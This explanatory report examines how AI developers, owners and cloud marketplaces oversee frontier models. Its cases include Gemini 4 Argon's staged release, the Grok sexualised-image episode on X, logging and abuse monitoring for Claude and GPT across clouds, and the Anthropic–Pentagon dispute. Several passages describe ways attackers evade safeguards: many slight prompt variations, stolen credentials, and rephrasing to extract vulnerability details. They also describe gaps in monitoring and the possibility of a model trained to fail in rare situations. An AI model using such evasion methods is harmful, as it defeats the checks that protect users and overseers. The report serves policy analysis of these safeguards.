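Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on September 30, 2026 but at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. The US government also received early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google made the model generally available on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, describes Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

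Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that month, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the risk of losing control of the model. Google also found that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its own research and development from end to end, though it was automating some parts.

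This is a large improvement on the short card of April 2025, and Google restricted access for 13 days even though it was trying to catch up with rivals. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the launch followed months of delays. Outside pressure may explain some of the change. Pichai had signed a White House accord on AI risks the day before the September announcement. The government had also set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models after it briefly made Anthropic suspend two of Anthropic's models in June.

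On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model, with cybersecurity and long tasks as its main strengths. A Google spokesperson had told Fortune in 2025 that Google would publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family". If Google still followed that policy, the report on Argon would have to serve for Carbon too. The framework requires another internal assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities that could materially undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google decides whether a version meets that condition.

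### How SpaceXAI came to own every stage

Elon Musk's company xAI developed the Grok models. It bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026, putting rockets, satellites, data centres, models and a social network under one company.

xAI's written safety rules have changed too. In August 2025, the company published a framework on malicious use and loss of control, with thresholds and procedures that it "may" use (xAI, 2025). On December 31, it replaced this with a framework that sorts a model's behaviour into three groups: how easily people can abuse it, whether it tends to do worrying things such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities that could be dangerous in the wrong hands (xAI, 2025). The latest version, published on June 30, 2026, keeps these groups and uses terms from the European Union's code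 of practice for general-purpose AI (xAI, 2026).

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applies the rules to one model. It includes tests for malicious use, loss of control, dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. By publishing it, xAI did more than it had for Grok 4, which still had no safety report more than a month after its July 2025 launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was much less favourable. SpaceXAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and its index relies on reviewers' judgement. It is hard to tell how much the merger contributed to SpaceXAI's fall, because Grok's most public failure came before the merger.

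### The sexualised images made with Grok

xAI already owned the model, the data centres and X when this episode began in late 2025. Grok had an account on X, and users could ask it to alter a photograph and post the result. People used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including children, as the law firm's account in Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes. Users apparently needed no special trick to get past a safeguard.

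AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1, Computer Weekly reports. In 53% of the images, people wore "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. The figures suggest that abuse was widespread before the new year, but they don't measure it directly, because some images may have shown invented people or users who wanted pictures of themselves.

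*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to respond. X first responded to the political pressure by limiting image creation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of possible abusers and probably made them easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could continue.

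Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. By January 15, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower restriction, under which Grok would stop "undressing" images of real people where this was illegal.

The fix came ten days after Ofcom's first contact and about three weeks after the start of the period that AI Forensics studied. No contract prevented an earlier fix. Engineers may have needed time to build a filter that blocked only abusive requests, but the company could have switched off image editing in the meantime.

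Many outsiders applied pressure in those weeks:

- **Regulators.** Ofcom could fine X or ask a court to block it in the UK. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.
- **App stores.** Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. Google could thus have restricted a competitor's model through a different part of its business.
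- **Courts.** A woman whose photographs users had altered sued xAI in New York. A lawsuit moves too slowly to stop images from spreading, but it may make the company pay.

Musk called the criticism an "excuse for censorship" (Ars Technica, *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*) and described a possible ban as an attack on free speech (Sky News, *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'*, 2026). X had earlier said it would suspend abusive accounts and report illegal images to the police, but these measures would not stop Grok from making such images.

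These pressures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. If X's restriction did depend on local law, the threat of legal action probably mattered more than the harm or the bad publicity.

### Whether size, reputation and other businesses make up for a missing partner

A cloud company that rented compute to xAI might have objected sooner. It could have read the news, and its contract might have allowed it to suspend a customer for illegal use. But it would also have been earning money from xAI, and Microsoft's experience with OpenAI's safety board suggests that partners don't always raise objections or listen to them. Without such a partner, xAI lacks a possible check, though it may be a weak one.

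A company's other businesses can also act as a check on its AI development. A harmful model could damage Google's advertising, cloud services and brand, and the company could withstand releasing a model late. Micah Hill-Smith, whose firm Artificial Analysis compares AI models, told Nolan that leading in models was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without leading. If he is right, Google should be under less pressure to cut a safety test short.

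The evidence from inside Google points partly the other way. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". Google said it wanted to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most intelligent model, to more people "asap". Google's size didn't prevent the late report either, though its reputation for reliability may help explain why the delay drew so much criticism and why Google documented Argon more fully.

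xAI's ownership of X made the harm from Grok's images worse by giving them an immediate audience. A separate model developer would have had to persuade a social network to carry them. But owning X also gave regulators more power over the company. Ofcom's case rests on X's duties as an online platform, and its threat to block X put far more at risk than Grok's income. Ofcom might have found it harder to act against a developer that sold the same image tool without a social network.

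Reputation restrains a company only if the people whose opinion it values want restraint. Some of Musk's supporters see fewer limits on Grok as an advantage, so criticism from regulators may do little to hurt his standing with them. A franchised restaurant's bad reputation also harms other owners in the chain, whereas Musk's companies bear most of the harm from theirs. He still treated the criticism as political.

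The two companies have similar ownership structures and very different safety records, so common ownership does not determine how careful a company is. It may still make the outcome depend more on a few people. Pichai or Musk can have a model withdrawn quickly, but if he doesn't want to, nobody supplying the compute can insist.

### The four questions at each company

Google holds both its test results and the records of how people use Gemini in its own products, but different departments may hold them, as happened with the warnings at Transocean. Outsiders depend mostly on what Google publishes and on the testers it invites. SpaceXAI also has both kinds of information. Outsiders learned about the Grok images because Grok's account posted them publicly, where AI Forensics could count them. If the same misuse had happened in private chats, only the company and the victims might have known.

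The Launch Review forum can refuse to approve a Gemini model, and Google's management can withdraw one at any time. At SpaceXAI, Musk ultimately makes these decisions, and no outside body has a publicly described power to delay a release. Customer contracts may still limit both companies, since a business that has paid for access may claim compensation if a model is withdrawn. Microsoft also sells Grok through its own cloud, so SpaceXAI may need Microsoft's help to withdraw it completely.

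Withdrawing Gemini would cost Google little relative to its size. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so losing $1 billion in sales would be about 0.25% of its annual revenue, compared with about 1.5% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Google could also use the idle chips for other products or rent them out, and it would recover a little of the loss through its stake in Anthropic if customers moved to Claude. The cost could be higher if Gemini is built into Search and other products, because withdrawing it could disrupt those too.

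SpaceXAI probably has even less to lose from restraint. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) cites a report that it was using only 11% of its chips' potential in spring 2026, and it already rents capacity to Anthropic. Restricting Grok's image tools in January would have lost it some subscribers and attention, but left it with no compute bills from an outside supplier. The company still took weeks to restrict them. Having little to lose is therefore not enough if the person in charge does not think the harm justifies stopping.

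Google would answer directly for harm caused by Gemini in its own products, and it could pay for all but the largest disasters. When it broke its promises about Gemini 2.5 Pro, it faced a public letter, since those promises were voluntary. SpaceXAI is also a large company, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* names the subsidiary that runs X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, so it depends heavily on whether a regulator can count the parent's revenue as well as the subsidiary's.

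## One company's model on another company's cloud

Google and SpaceXAI hold the records of everyone who uses their models on their own services. Anthropic and OpenAI often lack these records, because many businesses reach Claude and GPT through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Cloud marketplaces bring in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue. If a customer of one of these clouds misuses a model, the company that trained it may never see the evidence.

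### What happens to a request

Suppose Pell, the online pharmacy, switches from Larch's model to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line of models on general sale. It buys access through Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) catalogue. Pell already has an AWS account, so Amazon knows its name and contact address. Before Pell can send Fable a question, it has to change a setting to let AWS keep its data and read some of it. Otherwise Bedrock returns an error, as AWS's *Data retention* explains.

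A patient then types a question into Pell's website. Pell's software sends it to Bedrock with a credential that identifies Pell's account, and AWS runs Claude and returns the answer. AWS can tell that the question came from Pell, but not which patient asked it, unless the text identifies the patient.

Claude may refuse the request because Anthropic trained it to. Anthropic also says its real-time classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content, cover all traffic on these models. AWS stores the question and answer for up to 30 days, and its automated systems search them for signs of abuse. AWS staff may read what these systems flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may then email Pell for an explanation, and may suspend Pell's access if Pell breaks the rules or doesn't reply. AWS doesn't pass Pell's prompts to Anthropic.

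If Pell bought Fable through Microsoft instead, Microsoft would handle the login and the bill, but the question would go to Anthropic. Anthropic runs Fable for Microsoft's customers on its own infrastructure. Some less capable Claude models also run on Microsoft's machines (Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*). Microsoft calls Anthropic the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

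Amazon and Google Cloud sell a second version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself. To use Amazon's, a business gives Anthropic its name, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's usage policy (Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*). Amazon still sends the bill. Two pharmacies could both buy Claude from Amazon but use different versions, and Anthropic would hold patients' questions only from the pharmacy using the version it runs.

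The table shows who does what on each cloud. For Amazon it describes Bedrock, and for Google it describes the version of Claude that Google runs.

| Model and cloud | Runs the model | Knows the customer | Keeps the logs | Searches for misuse | Investigates | Can cut off the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon (all traffic, up to 30 days) | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
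| Claude Fable on Google | Google | Google | Google (all traffic, up to 30 days) | Google and Anthropic | Google | Google |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft | Anthropic | Microsoft, and Anthropic in part | Anthropic (all traffic, 30 days) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| GPT on Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon (flagged traffic, up to 30 days) | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| GPT on Google | Google | Google | Google (all traffic on the newest models, up to 30 days) | Google and OpenAI | Google | Google |
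| GPT on Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Most entries come directly from the companies' documentation. Microsoft's power to cut off customers is inferred from its control of logins and billing, and the claim that Amazon and Google run GPT themselves is also an inference. Customers can get exemptions from some of the logging. For example, large customers with a Microsoft account manager may apply to change how Microsoft monitors them for abuse when they use GPT on its cloud.

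An investigator might also need the customer's records, since only Pell can connect a question to a patient. Anthropic advises businesses that use Claude through Google or Microsoft to keep at least 30 days of logs (Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*), but doesn't appear to require this.

### Google watches its rivals' models more closely than its own

Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for Claude Fable and for OpenAI's newest models, which it designates "Advanced AI". For most of its own models, including the ordinary version of Gemini 4 Argon, it keeps only prompts that its classifiers find suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging too. Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests looser limits on cybersecurity work, is the only Gemini model with broader logging, but Google's staff don't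 review those logs for customers with a master agreement.

The stricter treatment of outside models probably comes at least partly from their developers. Anthropic requires the logging for Fable, and Google says that a customer who wants an exemption for an outside model needs the developer's approval. A separate developer has insisted on more monitoring than Google applies to most of its own models, which is modest evidence for keeping the two companies separate. It doesn't show that Gemini is less safe, because Google may have other safeguards and may have judged that most versions of Gemini give attackers less help.

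### The retention rule for Claude Fable

Before June 2026, a business with strict privacy needs could arrange zero data retention for Claude, which meant that nobody stored its prompts or Claude's answers once the model had replied. Anthropic released Fable on June 9 without this option. It now designates its most capable models as "Covered Models" and requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. *Covered Models* lists them and gives the terms. Customers can still have zero retention with Anthropic's other models.

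Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each may look like an innocent question, but together they are easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this example, along with state espionage and data extortion campaigns. Attackers also use login credentials stolen from legitimate businesses, and their requests look normal until somebody compares them with the business's usual traffic.

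Anthropic says its staff can't normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may do so when the automated systems flag something, and each access creates a record they can't alter. Anthropic deletes most data after 30 days but may keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

The rule was simplest to apply on Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic already ran the model. A Microsoft customer with zero retention has to set up a separate subscription for Fable. On Amazon, the rule conflicted with one of Bedrock's main attractions, that customers' data stayed with Amazon. At first, customers could use Fable on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. An analyst at the security firm Securosis argued that this ended Bedrock's neutrality and turned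 it into a "passthrough".

AWS still stores Fable traffic, but its own staff now do the review that Anthropic requires, and the old setting for sharing data with Anthropic no longer shares anything.

The arrangement on Google's cloud is less clear. Google tells customers they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's automated tools search the logs inside Google's systems. Google's notice may also be out of date, since it lists only the first versions of Fable and Mythos.

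Amazon's arrangement protects customers' privacy better, but it partly defeats the purpose of the rule, which was to let Anthropic compare many requests. Anthropic can no longer compare Bedrock traffic with traffic on its own service. AWS can look across all its Bedrock customers, but if an attacker sends half of the requests through Microsoft, AWS sees only the other half. AWS's reviewers may also know less than Anthropic's about how people get around Claude's safeguards.

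Some of this loss is avoidable. If AWS found a new kind of attack, it could describe the method to Anthropic without handing over any customer's text. Anthropic could then look for the same attack elsewhere and train the next model to resist it. Neither company has publicly described a duty to share attack methods. The Macondo blowout showed that such a duty would have to cover explaining the problem as well as passing on data.

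### The customers who objected

Microsoft was one of the first to object, even though it sells Fable. It reportedly restricted its own employees' use of the model because of the storage requirement (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). Its staff handle a lot of confidential material, and it also competes with Anthropic.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often face legal limits on who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers understood the reason for the rule but found it hard to use models that stored their data. If Anthropic also holds the data, a business may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite contracts.

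Some businesses had already objected to Anthropic handling their data at all. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic is the data processor there even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft offered no option to keep the processing in Europe.

Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Some of the largest American banks took part through an industry group, though not all of them had necessarily objected. Under the new system, a business can store the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data, but they send warnings to the business, whose staff investigate.

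CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Only eligible customers can use Fable without data retention, and only until the new system is ready for them. AWS says this exemption ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still check the traffic.

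The new system should work well against stolen credentials, because the business would want to act on a warning that a thief is using its account. It would do much less if the business itself were misusing the model, since the warning would go to the people responsible. Limiting eligibility to businesses that Anthropic trusts reduces that risk. The temporary exemption is a bigger concern, because Anthropic has let some enterprise customers go without stored data for months, even though it says that thieves have used such customers' credentials and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

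The rule also seems to have cost Anthropic sales. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus discusses Fable's data-retention problems, and he lists them among the causes of the company's slower growth in the third quarter. He also mentions customers' dislike of several other Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone how much the rule cost. Each percentage point of growth in that quarter was worth about $116 million, so the rule would have been expensive even if it caused only a small part of the slowdown.

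Anthropic bore most of that cost. If a hospital refused Fable on Bedrock and bought a GPT model there instead, Anthropic would lose the sale but Amazon would keep the customer. A cloud company that sells several developers' models can therefore enforce one developer's strict rule at little cost to itself. It also has little reason to help that developer make the rule easier to accept, unless the customer might leave for another cloud.

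### OpenAI's models on three clouds

When Azure was the only cloud that offered OpenAI's models to other companies' software, Microsoft did most of the monitoring of that use, except where OpenAI sold access directly. After Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026, Amazon and Google also began selling the models, and each monitors their use in its own way.

Google logs all traffic on OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days. Amazon keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and its staff don't read that traffic because AWS reviews content only for models whose developers require human review. If a customer sent the same 200 requests to the same GPT model on both clouds and Amazon's classifiers flagged none of them, Google would have 200 records and Amazon would have none. This difference matters most for the attacks that worried Anthropic, in which each request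 looks harmless.

Google also changed its description of who searches for misuse. On an earlier version of the Google Cloud page, Google listed only Claude models as "Advanced AI" and said that it ran the automated tools itself. On the current version, it adds OpenAI's models and says that Google and the model providers both run the tools. Read literally, this means OpenAI can see misuse on Google's cloud in a way that it can't on Amazon's, although Google doesn't say how much the developers can see.

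The spread to three clouds makes it harder to exclude a dangerous customer. Amazon's and Google's published rules cover suspension from their own services, but neither company's rules describe notifying the other. A customer that Amazon suspends could open an account with Google the same day. OpenAI would be the natural company to keep a shared list of banned customers, but each cloud provider would have to tell it which customers it had suspended and why. Sharing a customer's name would raise fewer privacy problems than sharing its prompts.

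### How Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners, and has to rely partly on that selection to limit the risks that Fable's safeguards address.

Anthropic used the same approach for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026. Microsoft listed it in its catalogue next to the ordinary Claude models and handled login and billing. It told customers that access was "solely at Anthropic's discretion" and that Anthropic gave priority to defensive cybersecurity work.

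Microsoft also required a stricter login for Mythos Preview. Customers could use other Claude models with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. For Mythos Preview, they had to sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Entra issues each user or program its own pass, which typically expires after an hour. A leaked pass is therefore much less useful than a leaked key, and easier to trace to an account.

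This control works only as well as the approved customers' own security. Entra can identify the account that sent a request but can't confirm that its owner sent it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access. Such access makes misuse harder to trace because the account holder isn't the person giving the instructions.

Microsoft added little protection of its own for Claude. In its spring 2026 documentation, it told customers to set up their own content filtering because its cloud didn't supply any for the model. Google has since promised more protection for Mythos, and it logs all traffic on every version. Mythos has such strong hacking abilities that a second company's logs are valuable even if the first company chose its customers well.

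### Grok on Microsoft's cloud

A cloud company can also be stricter than the developer. Microsoft sells Grok, the SpaceXAI model that people used to make sexualised images on X. If Microsoft turns on its content filters for Grok by default, as it did for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, its business customers get filters that SpaceXAI didn't choose and can't remove. For outside models that it hosts itself, Microsoft is also the data processor and doesn't share customers' prompts with the developer.

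Microsoft has a commercial reason to put limits on Grok. A business that buys Grok from Microsoft will probably blame Microsoft too if the model's output embarrasses it. Most of Microsoft's corporate customers presumably also want more limits on Grok than Musk's supporters do.

The benefit reaches only people who use Grok through Microsoft. Microsoft's filters could not have blocked the images on X in January 2026, which SpaceXAI made with its own machines and published on its own network. Microsoft could have stopped selling Grok in protest, but SpaceXAI didn't need Microsoft to keep the image tool running.

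### The four questions on a cloud marketplace

The developer tests the model, and on Bedrock the cloud company sees how customers use it, but each can also learn some of what the other knows. Amazon's researchers reportedly tested Fable after its release and found that rephrasing a question could make it reveal information about software vulnerabilities. They took the finding to the White House, according to media reports that Fortune (2026) cites. Amazon had good reasons to test a model it was selling, but it also owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic may find it hard to know when Amazon is acting out of concern for safety.

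The cloud company can suspend a customer or stop offering a model. The developer can set conditions on future releases, and on Microsoft's cloud it could stop serving Fable on its own because it runs the model there. On Bedrock it has to ask Amazon, as Larch had to ask Northgate. On June 12, three days after Fable's release, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US government export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Removal from another company's cloud can therefore be very quick. But both companies had a strong legal reason to act, so this case is weak evidence of how Amazon would respond if Anthropic made the same request because of a worrying test result.

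Suspending one abusive customer costs both companies very little, but withdrawing a model from every marketplace would cost the developer much more. If marketplaces brought in 44% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, that was roughly $7.5 billion, and a rule that drove away 5% of marketplace revenue would cost about $370 million a quarter. The cloud company would recover some of its loss when customers switched to another model in its catalogue.

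The companies' terms put much of the responsibility for harm on the customer. AWS says its customers are responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for the content they generate with it. Google says Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude on its cloud. The licence for each outside model that Microsoft hosts sets out how far the developer is accountable for it. A patient who took the wrong dose on Pell's advice would not have agreed to any of these terms, so the terms might settle which company ultimately pays without limiting whom the patient can sue.

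## Two disputes over military use

Cloud companies' terms make customers responsible for how they use a model, but an army is an unusual customer to hold to such terms because it works in secret and its government may regulate the supplier. Two companies have nevertheless tried to limit what a military customer could do. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Microsoft was the compute provider and didn't own the system the unit had built. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude. It had developed the model but didn't own the machines that ran it for the military.

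### What a compute provider could do about its customers

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The paper gives providers four roles:

- **Securing:** protecting models and data centres from theft and attack.
- **Recording:** keeping information about customers and their use of compute that a regulator could ask for.
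- **Verifying:** checking that customers are doing what they say they are doing.
- **Enforcing:** restricting or cutting off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do much of this without reading customers' data. A provider already knows roughly how much compute a customer uses and can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. For example, 10,000 chips working together at full power for two months are probably training a model. Chips whose load rises every morning and falls at night are probably answering users' requests.

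This information is of little help in identifying a customer's purpose, because chips that translate hotel reviews and chips that translate intercepted phone calls can look much the same from outside. The proposal also assumes that a government sets the rules and a company helps to apply them, whereas in both disputes companies tried to apply their own rules to a government.

### How Claude reached the Pentagon

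American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that they would jointly supply Claude to them, with Palantir's software running on Amazon's cloud. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

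The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how this worked. Claude Gov has only a monitor in place of the commercial version's real-time safeguards. The monitor gives each request a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Both bans were only contractual. If an analyst had told Claude to compile files on a million Americans, it might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have learned of the request.

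Anthropic also couldn't change or switch off a model it had already delivered, so it was in a weaker position than Larch, which could at least ask Northgate to take its model down.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

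The Pentagon mainly argued that authority over military operations should rest with elected officials and their appointees, because they answer for those operations and a supplier does not. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. An officer could then have to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Anthropic had offered the exceptions as a concession, and the court found no evidence that the company wanted any other part in operational decisions.

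Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. Anthropic is in a good position to judge this because it trains and tests the model. On surveillance, it said AI made things possible that existing law had not anticipated. This is more of a political judgement, and it's reasonable to object that Congress, not a software company, should decide what the government may do with lawfully collected data. But a company may refuse to sell its product for a legal use, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

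On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, so Hegseth's order, read literally, would have stopped them from selling Claude to anyone and from supplying the compute Anthropic needed to operate. The Pentagon had no power over Anthropic's compute contracts,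 but it could threaten the companies that supplied the compute.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, that the government had unlawfully punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon's views, and that no law allowed Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company. She had temporarily blocked these measures on March 26.

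The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. The majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the ruling.

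The courts also emphasised different technical facts. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military could not keep using an old version that remained "trapped in amber".

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable in principle, because testing might not reveal that Anthropic had trained a model to fail in rare situations. But the same concern applies to every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Anthropic differed in its refusal to accept the contract term and its public criticism, which the government said made the company impossible to trust.

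The Pentagon also relied on a question Anthropic had asked about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, but Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working.

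Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could check whether its bans were being followed. If such a question counts as evidence that a supplier is dangerous, other developers will have good reason not to ask.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the 2018 law was not meant to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over its contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive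 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Contractors can use Claude for their other customers.

### What the suppliers and contractors did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to the public and supplying Anthropic with compute. Industry groups whose members include the big cloud companies filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did the same in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

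Contractors were more cautious. Before Judge Lin's first order, many of those using Claude in government work were looking for ways to stop. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

Palantir's software had brought Claude into military systems. But the company depends heavily on government work, so it could hardly have enforced Anthropic's bans against the Pentagon even if it had known of a violation.

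The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider. The Pentagon wanted to show that it could manage without Anthropic, and it didn't say whether the remaining workflows included its most important work.

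Other parts of the government were building closer ties with Anthropic at the same time. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Judge Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

### The export order of June 2026

The government's second action against Anthropic affected ordinary customers. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Fortune (2026).

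Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to block only some users. A cloud company knows which business is paying for Claude, but it rarely knows the nationality of each person using it. An American hospital that buys Fable may have Canadian doctors and Filipino nurses, so blocking accounts outside the United States would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

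The Commerce Department gave the order to Anthropic, but the company running the model had to carry it out. Amazon did so on Bedrock at Anthropic's request, and Google presumably did the same for the version it runs. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic could switch Fable off itself.

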